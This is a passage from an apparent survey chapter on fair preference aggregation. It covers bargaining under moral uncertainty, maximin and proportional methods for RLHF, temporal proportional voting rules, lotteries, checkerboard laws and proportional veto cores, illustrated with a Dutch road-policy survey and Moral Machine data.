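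Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the same idea to one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. They treat the theories as bargaining parties and use her credence in each one in place of a population share. In one example, Jenny divides her credence equally between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person but puts much more weight on reducing extinction risk, while common-sense morality slightly favours helping the homeless but puts much more weight on not killing. If Jenny considers both decisions together, she maximises the Nash product by refusing to kill and giving the money to reducing extinction risk. This combination is worth 9 units on each theory, compared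 with 10 for that theory's favourite combination.

If she considers the decisions separately, she maximises the product by tossing a fair coin for each. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the method, because nobody can consider all of life's decisions at once and any smaller bundle seems arbitrary. A ministry would face the same difficulty in deciding whether to bundle this year's road programme with next year's, or with its railways.

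They also object to how the product treats risk. It can justify splitting a donation between two charities that rival theories favour, but a weighted coin toss that sends all the money to one of them scores just as well. They doubt that people who want to split a donation would be just as happy with the toss. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively preferred maximising expected choiceworthiness, with the theories' values on a common scale. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open which approach is better.

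*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a version in which each theory gets a share of the person's resources equal to her credence in it and can then bargain with the others. The classes could divide a road budget this way, but not a speed limit. However, bargaining suits classes better than theories in one respect. A ministry can find out what would happen if the classes failed to agree, whereas the disagreement point for theories is a metaphor because they can't actually leave a negotiation.

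### Training a language model for its worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied maximin to the training of language models. They fit a separate reward model for each group of annotators, using a procedure similar to latent class estimation. This procedure assigns each annotator to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits each model to its own annotators, and repeats. The designer fixes the number of groups in advance. The algorithm then trains the language model in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest average reward and adjusting the language model to raise that reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

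In a small test with simulated preferences, 80% of people wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them to be short. Training with a single reward model made the reviews positive but not short, while MaxMin training made them both. Ordinary training therefore failed to satisfy a minority preference that the majority could easily have accommodated. The test did not involve a conflict like Contest A, in which one side has to lose.

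A larger test used a 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 simulated annotators with different tastes. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original, averaged over three pairs of groups.

| Training method | Majority win rate | Minority win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, majority ten times larger | 55.0% | 45.4% |

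MaxMin scored 12 points higher than the last row for the minority, but the second row is a fairer benchmark because MaxMin training used equal numbers of people from the two groups. MaxMin beat the second row by about four points for the minority and one for the majority, on only 50 test prompts.

The method also requires comparing reward levels across groups, which the data cannot determine. A Bradley–Terry reward model uses only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would leave its predicted choices unchanged, but that group might then never count as the worst off. Designers therefore have to set the zero point of each group's rewards before they can identify the lowest. According to *MPO* (2025), balancing competing objectives also makes training unstable, and fitting several reward models takes a lot of computation.

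Small minorities cause another problem. Their reward models learn only from their own few comparisons, so they can be inaccurate. When Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review test, the minority had to make up about 20% of the population before the groups reached some form of parity. Their remedy assumes that the groups judge answers by the same underlying traits but weight them differently:

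reward for a group = sum over all traits of (the group's weight on the trait × the answer's score on the trait)

The method uses everyone's comparisons to learn how to score the traits. Only the weights are specific to each group, so the method has much less to estimate from a small group's answers.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with simulated groups whose preferences partly overlapped. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority mainly wanted positive reviews but also preferred short ones. In a school mathematics task, both groups valued correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted detailed explanations. Higher scores are better.

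| Task | Minority share | Minority: MaxMin | Minority: SharedRep | Majority: MaxMin | Majority: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| Film reviews | 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.405 | 0.598 |
| Mathematics | 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.522 | 0.599 |

With a 1% minority, SharedRep was better for both groups in both tasks. In mathematics, however, the original method was better for the minority once the minority's share reached 15%.

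In a third task, which used chat responses, the majority had the lower scores, unlike in the usual case. With a 1% minority, SharedRep raised the minority's average from −0.04 to 0.02, while the majority's fell from −0.12 to −0.33. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise the minority's improvement, but the result was worse by the maximin standard, which protects whichever group does worst, regardless of its size.

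### When a few people decide for everyone

Under maximin, the size of the worst-off class makes no difference. The tax-focused class decides Contest A with 14% of the population, and would still decide it with 0.1%. Estimates are also least certain for small classes, and the lowest of several uncertain scores is often one that was underestimated by chance. A class can also gain by exaggerating. If the safety-focused class claimed to care only about injuries and deaths, policy 3 would score 0 for it and policy 7 would win.

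A defender of maximin could reply that the rule is right to disregard the size of a group, because a small group in serious danger should not have to grow before anyone protects it. This argument is convincing for a few cyclists whom a new junction might kill, but much less so for a few motorists who strongly dislike a tax. A designer could therefore apply maximin only to serious harms. Ignoring classes below a certain size would be simpler, but it would leave some of the people the rule is meant to protect without protection.

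The other main objection is that maximin accepts large losses for many people in return for a small gain for a few. In 1975 Harsanyi gave the example of a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. The drug would let one patient, who is otherwise healthy, recover, but would give the other, who has terminal cancer, only a few more months. Maximin gives the drug to the second patient because he is worse off. Contest A is less extreme. Choosing policy 3 raises the lowest score by only 0.06 and lowers each safety-focused person's score by 0.44, but it raises each tax-focused person's score by 0.55 and each time-focused person's by 0.43.

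Rawls replied to objections of this kind that he meant maximin for a society's basic institutions, not for small-scale choices like a doctor's. This reply defends his theory but offers little support for using maximin to choose a single road programme. The support might be stronger if a machine applied one rule to many public decisions over many years, because such a rule would resemble an institution.

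Maximising the Nash product avoids the worst of these trades, since it would not take most of what other classes have to raise one class from 0.27 to 0.28. But even when classes are weighted by size, a tiny class can determine the result if it would lose little from disagreement. Suppose 99% of people prefer plan A to plan B by 1 unit, and the other 1% prefer B to A by 1 unit. If talks fail, the 99% end up 200 units below their value for B, while the 1% end up only 1.1 units below theirs. Plan B, which the 1% prefer, then has the higher Nash product. A designer can prevent this by choosing a different disagreement point, but would have to explain why a weak bargaining position should not count.

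Another compromise is to guarantee every class a minimum score and then choose the qualifying policy with the highest weighted sum. With a minimum of 0.20, both policies in Contest A qualify and policy 7 wins. With a minimum of 0.25, only policy 3 qualifies, so it wins. The survey shows how much each class would lose under each minimum, but choosing between the minimums is a moral decision.

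## Dividing decisions among classes over time

A ministry or a machine may decide thousands of cases for the same people, so a class that loses one case could win another. Ordinary majority voting does nothing to spread wins among classes. If the Dutch ministry faced 100 decisions that each divided people as Contest B does, the safety-focused class would win all 100, with 65% of the votes each time.

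*Perpetual voting* takes earlier decisions into account when making the next one. Martin Lackner introduced it in 2020, according to *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026). Lackner began with protections for individuals, such as a limit on how long anyone can go without a win. Later researchers have focused on *proportionality* for groups, which means that a group with 20% of the voters should get its way in at least about 20% of the decisions.

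### What counts as a fair share

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) defines proportionality for a sequence of rounds. In each round, every voter approves one or more options and the rule picks one. A group *agrees* in a round if there is an option that all its members approve. The definitions cover every set of voters who agree, so nobody has to divide the population into classes beforehand.

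Suppose a group makes up a share α of the voters and agrees in all T rounds. It is then owed αT decisions, rounded down. There are two ways to count them:

- *Weak proportional justified representation* (weak PJR) counts a decision if at least one member of the group approves it, and this can be a different member each time.
- *Weak extended justified representation* (weak EJR) requires at least one member to approve that many decisions personally.

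The full versions, PJR and EJR, also protect groups that agree in only some rounds. A group that agrees in k rounds is owed αk decisions, rounded down.

In an example from Chandak and colleagues, four voters make eight decisions. The table shows which options each approves.

| Voter | Rounds 1–6 | Rounds 7–8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | a, b |
| 2 | a, c | a, c |
| 3 | d | e |
| 4 | d | f |

Voters 1 and 2 are half the population and agree on option a in every round, so both weak conditions entitle them to four of the eight decisions. Voters 3 and 4 agree in only six rounds, so the weak conditions guarantee them nothing as a pair, but the full conditions entitle them to three decisions. The sequence b, b, c, c, d, d, e, f satisfies PJR, although voters 1 and 2 each approve only two of the decisions. EJR rules out that sequence but allows d, d, d, d, a, a, a, a.

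These guarantees are close to the strongest possible. Chandak and colleagues prove that if every group owed 0.99 of a decision were entitled to a whole one, then in some cases no sequence of decisions could satisfy all such claims.

If each Dutch class favoured a different option in every one of 100 decisions, its guarantee would follow directly from its share.

| Class | Share | Decisions guaranteed out of 100 |
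|---|---|---|
| Tax-focused | 13.9% | 13 |
| Safety-focused | 64.6% | 64 |
| Time-focused | 21.5% | 21 |

Two decisions are left over because of rounding. All four conditions give these figures, because each class's members vote alike and nobody else votes with them. In contests like A and B, where the minorities vote together, the conditions guarantee them 35 decisions in total.

Under proportionality, the average person gets her way less often. If the safety-focused class wins all 100 decisions, the average person gets her way 65% of the time. If it wins 65 and the minorities win 35, the average falls to 54%. Someone who defends the split has to argue that spreading the wins more evenly is worth this loss.

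### Three rules for sharing out decisions

*Sequential Phragmén* adapts a method that Edvard Phragmén proposed in 1894 for electing the Swedish parliament. Each decision places a fixed load on the supporters of the winning option, starting with those whose load is lightest so far. In each round, the rule picks the option whose supporters would end up with the lowest load.

Suppose 1,000 people face Contest B repeatedly, 646 of them safety-focused, and each decision creates a load of 1,000 units.

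| Decision | Load on each safety-focused person if policy 7 wins | Load on each minority member if policy 11 wins | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55 | 2.82 | Policy 7 |
| 2 | 3.10 | 2.82 | Policy 11 |
| 3 | 3.10 | 5.65 | Policy 7 |
| 4 | 4.64 | 5.65 | Policy 7 |
| 5 | 6.19 | 5.65 | Policy 11 |

After 100 decisions, policy 7 has won 65 times and policy 11 has won 35. The rule needs no information about future decisions, and its guarantee holds after every decision. It satisfies proportional justified representation (PJR) but not even the weak form of extended justified representation (EJR). In a counterexample, ten voters face the same options ten times. Three approve a and b, four approve a and c, two approve b and c, and one approves only b. The rule alternates between a and b. Six voters approve c, so weak EJR requires at least one of them to approve six of the outcomes, but each approves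 only five.

Chandak and colleagues left open whether any rule that can be applied without knowing the number of rounds satisfies weak EJR. Such a rule would also settle a question about electing committees that *Robust Committee Voting, or The Other Side of Representation* (2025) still described as a major open problem.

The *Method of Equal Shares* gives every voter the same budget of imaginary money. The price of a decision is the voters' combined budget divided by the number of decisions, so that number must be known in advance. Only people who approve an option pay for it, and the rule picks the option whose highest-paying supporter pays the least.

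This method satisfies weak EJR, but the minorities may have to wait for their share. If the three Dutch classes always favour different options, the safety-focused class wins the first 64 decisions because it has the most people to split the price. Once that class has nearly run out of money, the time-focused class wins the next 21 decisions and the tax-focused class wins the 13 after that. No class can afford either of the last two decisions, so another rule has to settle them.

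A class that agrees only on the early decisions may therefore win fewer than its size warrants. Chandak and colleagues give an example with eight voters and 16 decisions. Five voters agree on every decision, while the other three agree with each other only on the first ten. The five win all ten, and each of the other three then wins two of the last six alone. Extended justified representation (EJR) would give at least one of those three voters three wins.

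*Proportional Approval Voting* is based on a rule that Thorvald Thiele published in 1895. It compares whole sequences of decisions and picks the one with the highest score:

score = sum over all voters of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/U)

Here U is the number of decisions the voter approves. Each voter's first win adds one point, and the sixth win adds 1/6 of a point. Over eight repetitions of Contest B, the rule chooses policy 7 five times and policy 11 three times. A sixth win for policy 7 would add 0.646/6, or 0.108 points per head of the population, which is less than the 0.354/3, or 0.118, added by the third win for policy 11.

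This rule works only if every option and every vote is known in advance, and finding the best sequence can take far too long when there are many decisions. A faster version that improves one decision at a time gives the same guarantee.

| Rule | What it must know in advance | Strongest guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Nothing | PJR |
| Method of Equal Shares | The number of decisions | Weak EJR |
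| Proportional Approval Voting | All options and votes | EJR |

Knowing all the rounds in advance can also make some voters better off without making others worse off. Suppose that, out of seven voters, five always agree and the other two agree only in the first two of seven rounds. Sequential Phragmén and the Method of Equal Shares give the five voters the first five rounds and then give the other two one round each. Proportional Approval Voting lets the pair win the first two rounds together, so each of them gets two wins instead of one, and the five still get five. This rule needs all the decisions in advance, so a ministry planning a four-year programme could use it, but a self-driving car, which meets its cases one at a time, could not.

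### Countries as voters

Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on the Moral Machine data. Each participant had answered too few dilemmas for an accurate individual model, so the researchers trained one model for each of the 197 countries with more than 100 responses and used these models as the voters. For comparison, they trained a single global model on 100 responses from each country.

The test had 100 rounds with 100 possible outcomes in each. The outcomes came from a pool of 240,000, narrowed to the 500 on which the country models disagreed most. Each country approved only its favourite outcome, and the global model chose the outcome it scored highest. The researchers then measured how often each country got the outcome it had approved.

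They summarised inequality between countries with the *Gini coefficient*, which is the average gap in satisfaction between two randomly chosen voters, divided by twice the average satisfaction. It is zero when everyone is equally satisfied. In the Dutch example it would be 0.35 if the safety-focused class won every decision and 0.13 under the 65–35 split.

The global model and a simple vote for the most popular outcome made the same choice in 84% of rounds, and their results were almost identical on every measure. Five rules that aim at proportionality, including the three above, had much lower Gini coefficients and gave more satisfaction to the country at the 25th percentile. Training the global model on equal numbers of responses from each country therefore did not make it share decisions among the countries.

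The difference largely disappears when the outcomes are a random sample. The country models then mostly favour the same outcomes, so any sensible rule will make choices that match most of the models.

The main test also puts the global model at a disadvantage, because each country approved only one outcome out of 100, so its second choice counted for no more than its last. A global model that always chose every country's second choice would have scored zero. Iceland and India had one vote each, so the results describe fairness between countries, not between people. Chandak and colleagues call the experiment small and say it does not justify automating moral reasoning.

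Their other data came from elections in California and Colorado, where ballots covered many offices and yes-or-no questions. Proportional Approval Voting would have spread satisfaction more evenly than counting each contest separately, as was actually done, and would have barely lowered the average. The average probably would have fallen so little because voters who disagreed on one question often agreed on another, unlike in the Dutch example, where the same two sides oppose each other every time.

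### Sharing by lottery

*Random dictatorship* picks one person at random and follows that person's first choice. Each class therefore has influence in proportion to its size. Feffer and colleagues point out that people also have no reason to lie, because a person's answer matters only if the lottery picks that person.

Even with a new draw for each decision, a lottery delivers these shares only on average. Over 100 draws, the tax-focused class would usually win between 7 and 21 decisions, and it would win fewer than 13 just over a third of the time. The lottery also excludes compromises. If half the people love plan A and hate plan B, the other half feel the reverse, and everyone likes plan C nearly as much as their favourite, the lottery never picks C.

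The economist Richard Zeckhauser doubted that one person's preferences should settle "momentous social decisions". This objection is much stronger if a single draw sets the rules for every self-driving car than if each small project gets its own draw. Conitzer was also concerned that people may trust their colleagues' judgement more than that of a random member of the public.

### Training a model to give proportional answers

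A language model already chooses its answers with certain probabilities, so developers could train it to behave like such a lottery. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a method they call *population-proportional alignment*. It satisfies four axioms:

- *Monotonicity*: an option never becomes less likely because someone ranks it higher.
- *Pareto efficiency*: the model follows unanimous preferences.
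- *Population-proportional alignment*: an option's probability is at least a positive fraction, α, of the share of people who rank it first. If α is 1, every group gets its full share.
- *Population-bounded manipulability*: a group's size limits how likely it can make its favourite by lying.

Random dictatorship satisfies all four, but developers cannot reproduce it from pairwise comparisons alone. Suppose half the people rank the junctions first, the motorway second and the tax cut third, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pairwise vote is a tie. Every vote would also tie if half ranked the motorway first, the junctions second and the tax cut third, and the other half ranked them in reverse. The comparisons are identical, even though the motorway is nobody's first choice in the first population and the first choice of half the people in the second.

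Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit on the share of people who rank each option first. These people choose that option in every comparison, so their share cannot be larger than the option's lowest vote share in any pairwise vote. The method selects each option with probability proportional to this limit.

| Option | Worst pairwise result | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 7 | 64.6%, against policy 11 | 64.6% |
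| Policy 11 | 35.4%, against policy 7 | 35.4% |
| Policy 3 | 0%, against policy 11 | 0% |

In this case the method matches random dictatorship exactly. It does less well in the tied populations, where half the people rank one plan first and half another. It gives each of the three plans a probability of one-third, so each group gets only two-thirds of its share. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share with M options, so two-thirds is the most such a method can guarantee with three. The guaranteed limit on what a group can achieve by lying is also loose. A group with a share w can never raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2, which is 57% for the tax-focused class, about four times its share.

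No method can be proportional and also always choose an option that beats every other in majority votes. Kim and colleagues add an adjustable setting that gradually shifts the method from proportionality to choosing the majority winner. In the Dutch example, policy 7's probability is 65% at a setting of 0, 71% at 1 and 97% at 10.

The method was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF and Nash learning recommended films that people preferred to a random one 77% to 78% of the time, but at least one group's favourite was never recommended. People preferred the proportional method's recommendations to a random film only 60% of the time, but it gave every group at least 49% of its share.

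They also trained a small language model and compared it with one trained by direct preference optimisation, a common method that doesn't use a separate reward model. The win rate below is measured against the original model, and the last two columns show how much of its share the worst-served group received.

| Test | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, standard | Share received, proportional | Share received, standard |
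|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colours | 62% | 86% | 9% | 0% |
| Level of expertise | 76% | 77% | 14% | 13% |
| Writing style | 84% | 85% | 50% | 38% |

The method was fairer than the standard one in all three tests, but in two of them the worst-served group still got less than a sixth of its share. Kim and colleagues treat the language-model results as initial evidence, partly because the tests of expertise and style relied on another model to classify which group each answer suited.

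### Wins are not all worth the same

A class can win its fair share of decisions and still lose the ones that matter most to it. Suppose 100 decisions alternate between cases like Contest A and cases like Contest B. Because the votes are the same each time, sequential Phragmén gives the minorities 35 wins, 16 in Contest A and 19 in Contest B. The table compares this with placing all 35 wins in Contest B. Each class's gains and losses are in its own units of utility, relative to the majority winning every decision.

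| Class | 16 wins in A and 19 in B | All 35 wins in B |
|---|---|---|
| Tax-focused | Gains 155 | Gains 173 |
| Time-focused | Gains 128 | Gains 140 |
| Safety-focused | Loses 89 | Loses 44 |

Every class would prefer the second arrangement, but a rule that counts only wins cannot identify it as better. The comparison doesn't require a common unit, since it depends only on how much each class cares about one contest relative to the other.

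Chandak and colleagues suggest extending the rules to account for how much each issue matters to each voter. That would give voters a reason to exaggerate, though no proportional rule is immune to dishonest voting even without this extension. Under sequential Phragmén, for example, a voter can withhold approval from an option that is sure to win, avoid sharing the load for it, and have more influence later. The order of the decisions can also change the result, so an official could arrange for the minorities to win early votes on road signs and the majority to win later ones on motorways.

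The guarantees also count decisions that nobody disputes. All three Dutch classes agree on 74 of the 120 pairs of survey policies. If the ministry's decisions resembled these 120 pairs, simple majority voting would give the tax-focused class its way about 77% of the time and the time-focused class about 73%, far more than their shares. Both minorities would still get more than their shares without the unanimous pairs, because each often sides with the majority against the other. The tax-focused class would win 39% of the disputes and the time-focused class 28%. Proportional rules help these minorities only when the same two sides keep opposing each other, as in Contests A and B.

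### Dworkin's objection to checkerboard laws

Alternating between safe and fast policies may be fair to the classes but unfair to the people affected by particular decisions. Two cyclists might use identical junctions, but the ministry made only one safer because the safety-focused class won that decision. Ronald Dworkin called such laws "checkerboard" laws. Crowe's *Dworkin on the Value of Integrity* quotes Dworkin's example of a parliament that is divided over abortion and makes abortion a crime only for women born in even years.

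Each side might prefer that law to total defeat, and voting for it might be the most a legislator can do for her convictions. Dworkin still thought we would reject it. He argued that a government should have *integrity*, meaning that one coherent set of principles should justify all its laws. A government that passes a checkerboard law has to rely on a principle in half of the cases and reject it in the other half.

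The principle of sharing power in proportion to numbers does not explain what is wrong with the birth-year law, because it could justify that law if the population were evenly divided. This is true even if the principle is coherent, as a supporter of proportional rules could argue.

Crowe argues that integrity matters only as a means of respecting the basic principles behind a legal system, much as a party's policy paper should be consistent with its platform. On this view, whether a government may take turns depends on what those principles are. A country founded on power-sharing between communities might allow it, though probably not where a person's safety is at stake. Robert Westmoreland rejects Dworkin's claim that only integrity can explain why checkerboard laws are wrong. If he is right, rejecting Dworkin's theory of law would not answer the objection to such laws.

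People accept many proportional compromises. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a university department where 20% of the staff work on one topic and get at least one of every five appointments. Coalition governments also divide policies between parties. These arrangements differ from the birth-year law because the decisions concern different things, or because something is too scarce for everyone to have it. A council that can afford to rebuild only one of two identical junctions must treat like cases differently, and taking turns or drawing lots is a fair way to do so. If it could afford both but rebuilt only one, a cyclist at the other junction would have a good complaint.

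### Which road decisions can be shared out?

Annual investment projects are good candidates for sharing because the budget is limited, each project can stand alone, and a new junction remains useful after a different class has chosen the next project. The vehicle tax is less suitable because one class's increase can cancel the cut another class made the year before, leaving neither with the tax it wanted even though each had won a decision.

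Self-driving cars need one fixed rule for whether to stop for people at a crossing. Pedestrians cannot know which class's turn it is, so alternating between rules would cause injuries, which all three classes want to avoid. Each road also needs a fixed speed limit so that drivers know what it is, but limits can differ between roads for reasons such as a school or a separate cycle path.

A standing rule can itself aim at proportionality. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, replace the ordinary average of people's weights, which can leave a minority with almost nothing, with an *angular mean*. This is the set of weights that minimises

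sum over all classes of (class share × squared angle between the rule's weights and the class's weights)

The angular mean provably agrees with each class on at least that class's share of all pairs of options, if the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose 70% of people want exactly the opposite of what the other 30% want. The ordinary average of their weights always follows the majority. The angular mean is 54° from the majority's weights and 126° from the minority's, so it agrees with the majority on 70% of pairs and with the minority on 30%.

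If the two groups disagree only about speed, it achieves this split by giving weight to something neither group cares about, such as how far north a road is. Weights 54° away from the majority's must put about 0.59 on speed and 0.81 on that other feature. Northern roads might then get one policy and southern roads the other for no reason related to traffic. This resembles Dworkin's birth-year law, even though the machine applies the same formula everywhere.

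Such extreme opposition is rare in the data that Baharav and colleagues examined. In a sample of 137 Moral Machine participants, two people's weights were on average only 21° apart, and all five methods tested gave almost the same results. The results differed more when the researchers kept only the two features that divided people most. In data on kidney allocation, the worst-served person then got 0.3 times her proportional share of agreement under the ordinary average, 3.3 times under the angular mean, and 76 times under a rule that rebalances people's influence within each batch of decisions. No fixed set of weights can guarantee everyone a fair share in each batch, though the shortfall shrinks as batches get larger.

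This standard also counts pairs that nobody disputes, so the safety-focused class's ranking would satisfy it in the Dutch case. A ministry that wants to give the minorities more than that could set low limits near homes and schools and higher ones on motorways. The time-focused class would benefit on long journeys, and the safety-focused class would benefit where people walk and cycle. Anyone who objected to a road's limit could check the reason for it.

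## Vetoes, rights and individual settings

A class that wins its fair share of road decisions may still find some of the decisions it loses intolerable. A society can instead remove some matters from the collective choice. Groups can veto options, individuals can have rights that no total overrides, or people can each choose for themselves.

### How a proportional veto works

Suppose 100 people choose among three options, *a*, *b* and *c*. Sixty rank *a* first, *b* second and *c* third, while the other forty rank *b* first, *c* second and *a* third. Majority rule picks *a*. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, use this example to show that the best choice depends on what the options are. If they are candidates for president, *a* has the stronger claim, because 60% of the public would keep challenging *b*. If they are terms for ending an armed conflict,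 *a* is a poor choice, because the forty people who rank it last may go on fighting.

Voting by veto works from the bottom of people's rankings. In the version that Dennis Mueller proposed in 1978, each person suggests an option, the group adds the status quo, and people take turns striking off the option they like least until one remains. In 1981 Hervé Moulin extended the idea to groups of any size, giving each group

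vetoes = (number of options × the group's share of voters, rounded up) − 1

For the forty people, 3 × 0.4 is 1.2, which rounds up to 2. Subtracting 1 gives them one veto, so they can strike off a. The sixty also have one veto and can strike off c, which leaves b.

Members of a group may disagree about which options are worst, so they can use their vetoes only where they agree. A group with k vetoes *blocks* an option if its members all prefer the same set of options to it, and that set includes all but k of the options on the list. The options that no group can block form the *proportional veto core*. Moulin proved that the core is never empty, and that giving groups more vetoes could make it empty.

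As the example shows, a rule that always picks from the core cannot always pick a majority's first choice. *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation* (Kondratev and Ianovski, 2024) lists cases where planners have accepted this trade-off, including the siting of a wind farm and the disposal of spent nuclear fuel.

### The veto applied to the Dutch policies

With 16 policies on the list, the utilities that Martinho and colleagues published give the following result.

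| Class | Share | Vetoes | Policies the class can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-focused | 13.9% | 2 | 5, 15 |
| Time-focused | 21.5% | 3 | 5, 8, 16 |
| Safety-focused | 64.6% | 10 | 3, 4, 5, 8, 10, 11, 13, 14, 15, 16 |

Neither minority can block policy 7 alone. The time-focused class ranks it twelfth, so the class would need five vetoes to block it, and having that many takes more than 31% of the population. Together the minorities have five vetoes, but they would also need to agree on eleven policies that are better than policy 7, and they agree on only eight.

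The majority, by contrast, can block policy 11, its seventh choice. A veto proportional to class size gives the largest class most of the vetoes, and here the majority uses them against the compromise that the Borda count and the weighted sum selected. This result is fragile, because the majority could no longer block policy 11 if its share fell to 62.5%.

However, policy 7 is not in the core. All voters together have 15 vetoes, enough to block any policy if they all prefer another. All three classes rank policy 1 first because it improves all four effects, so it is the only policy in the core. A voting rule is hardly needed when one policy can cut taxes, travel time, injuries and deaths all at once, so shorter lists of policies are more informative.

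| Options on the list | What survives the vetoes |
|---|---|
| 7 and 11 | Policy 7 |
| 7, 11 and 3 | Policy 11 |
| 7, 11, 3 and the present situation | The present situation |

With two options, a group needs more than half the votes to have a veto, so the result is the same as a majority vote. With three options, the minorities' 35.4% of the votes is just over the third needed for a veto. They strike off policy 7, and the majority strikes off policy 3. Adding the present situation as a fourth option gives the majority a second veto, which it uses on policy 11. The present situation, which is nobody's favourite, then survives because it is nobody's worst option.

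An official could also weaken the minorities by adding bad options to the list. Kondratev and Ianovski prove that if enough options that everyone ranks last are added, only the whole population can block any of the original options. Policy 5 already has part of this effect, since all three classes rank it last. Without it, the time-focused class would still have three vetoes and could block policy 4 as well as 8 and 16. If two more policies as bad as policy 5 were added, the class could block none of the others.

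*Veto by consumption*, a rule that picks from the core, avoids this problem. All voters "eat" their lowest-ranked remaining option at the same speed, and the last option to disappear wins. Everyone eats the padding together before starting on the real options, so the padding doesn't affect the result.

Other veto rules give up some of this protection for a better average result. Under Plurality Veto, each option starts with one point per first-place vote, and voters take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those that still have points. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) reports that this rule achieves the best possible *metric distortion*, which is 3. This means that if disagreement is represented as distance, the winner's total distance from the voters is at most three times the smallest possible.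 But an option that more than half of voters rank first always wins, so policy 7 would beat policy 11 on all three short lists.

### Which options should a society accept at all?

A veto core can contain an option that nobody finds acceptable. Suppose three people, each with one veto, consider plans A, B, C and D. All three find D unacceptable. Each also finds one other plan unacceptable, a different one for each person, and likes it slightly less than D. Each person vetoes her worst plan, so only D survives, although A, B and C were each acceptable to two people.

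Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, avoid this by asking people which options they accept as well as how they rank them. Their aim is to decide which options should have society's consent, leaving the final choice to a later step. Any number can pass, including none. They give three reasons for withholding consent:

- *Insufficient support*: too few people accept the option.
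- *Harm to a minority*: the option comes at a disproportionate cost to some group.
- *A decisively better option*: for instance, everyone accepts something else on the list, but not this.

They use a fixed threshold, such as acceptance by half the voters, to rule out options with insufficient support. To rule out options that harm a minority, they propose the *disapproval veto core*, which is Moulin's core with the restriction that people cannot help to block an option they accept. To rule out options when others are decisively better, they adapt the *Smith set*, a standard way of finding the strongest options when majority votes form cycles. In their version, if everyone accepts some options, all the rest are excluded.

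The disapproval veto core lets through options with very little support, since scattered objectors may not agree on enough better alternatives. Doubling everyone's vetoes would fix this but would also double the power of tiny groups. Dong and colleagues therefore propose an *approval-weighted* core, which compares a group of objectors with the people who accept the option instead of with the whole population. Such a group blocks an option if

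size of group / number of people who accept the option > share of options that the group does not unanimously prefer to it

The group's power grows as support for the option shrinks, and an option needs the support of at least half the population to pass. In the worst case for a group the size of the tax-focused class, where everyone else accepts what it opposes, it can exclude about 16% of the options, compared with 14% under the disapproval core and 28% with doubled vetoes.

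To apply these tests to the Dutch policies, we count a class as accepting a policy if its members are more likely than not to support it over the present situation. These five of the 16 policies pass at least one test.

| Policy | Classes that accept it | Disapproval core | Approval-weighted core | All three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | All | Passes | Passes | Passes |
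| 6 | Safety, time | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 12 | Tax, safety | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 7 | Safety | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The disapproval core contains exactly the five policies that the safety-focused majority accepts, so here it protects neither minority. Under the approval-weighted core, the time-focused class can block policy 7 because the class is 33% as large as the group that accepts the policy, which is more than the 31% of listed policies that the class does not prefer to policy 7. The survey is too small for us to rely on this two-point margin.

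If policies 3, 7 and 11 were the only options, none would pass the approval-weighted test. The ministry would presumably leave the roads as they are.

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on Moral Machine data by treating 137 countries as voters. They estimated each country's weights on 24 moral features and had the countries judge 100 randomly generated policies for self-driving cars. In half of the 60 elections, each country accepted its top 20%, 30% or 40% of policies. In the rest, a country accepted any policy that matched its view on more than half of the dilemmas it felt strongly about.

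| Rule | Elections in which a policy passed without majority support | Support for the least popular policy that passed (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 0 of 60 | 52% |
| Disapproval core | 60 of 60 | 28% |
| Approval-weighted core | 0 of 60 | 61% |
| All three tests | 0 of 60 | 100% |

The experiment provides little evidence about protecting minorities. Even the plain majority threshold never passed a policy that a minority should have been able to block, and every election included at least one policy that all 137 countries accepted. Minority protection made more difference in two of the other datasets. In 37 of 60 elections about kidney patients, and in 50 of 319 about which AI responses to ethical questions were acceptable, the majority threshold passed an option that a minority should have been able to block.

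Even unanimous consent depends on whom the survey includes. All three Dutch classes accept policy 2, which cuts taxes, travel time and injuries but causes five more deaths a year, but the survey left out people who never drive. Including them might not be enough, because a group needs more than a sixteenth of the population to have any veto over 16 policies. The people who cycle through one dangerous junction are far fewer than that, so they need a protection that does not depend on the size of their group.

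### Sen's liberal paradox

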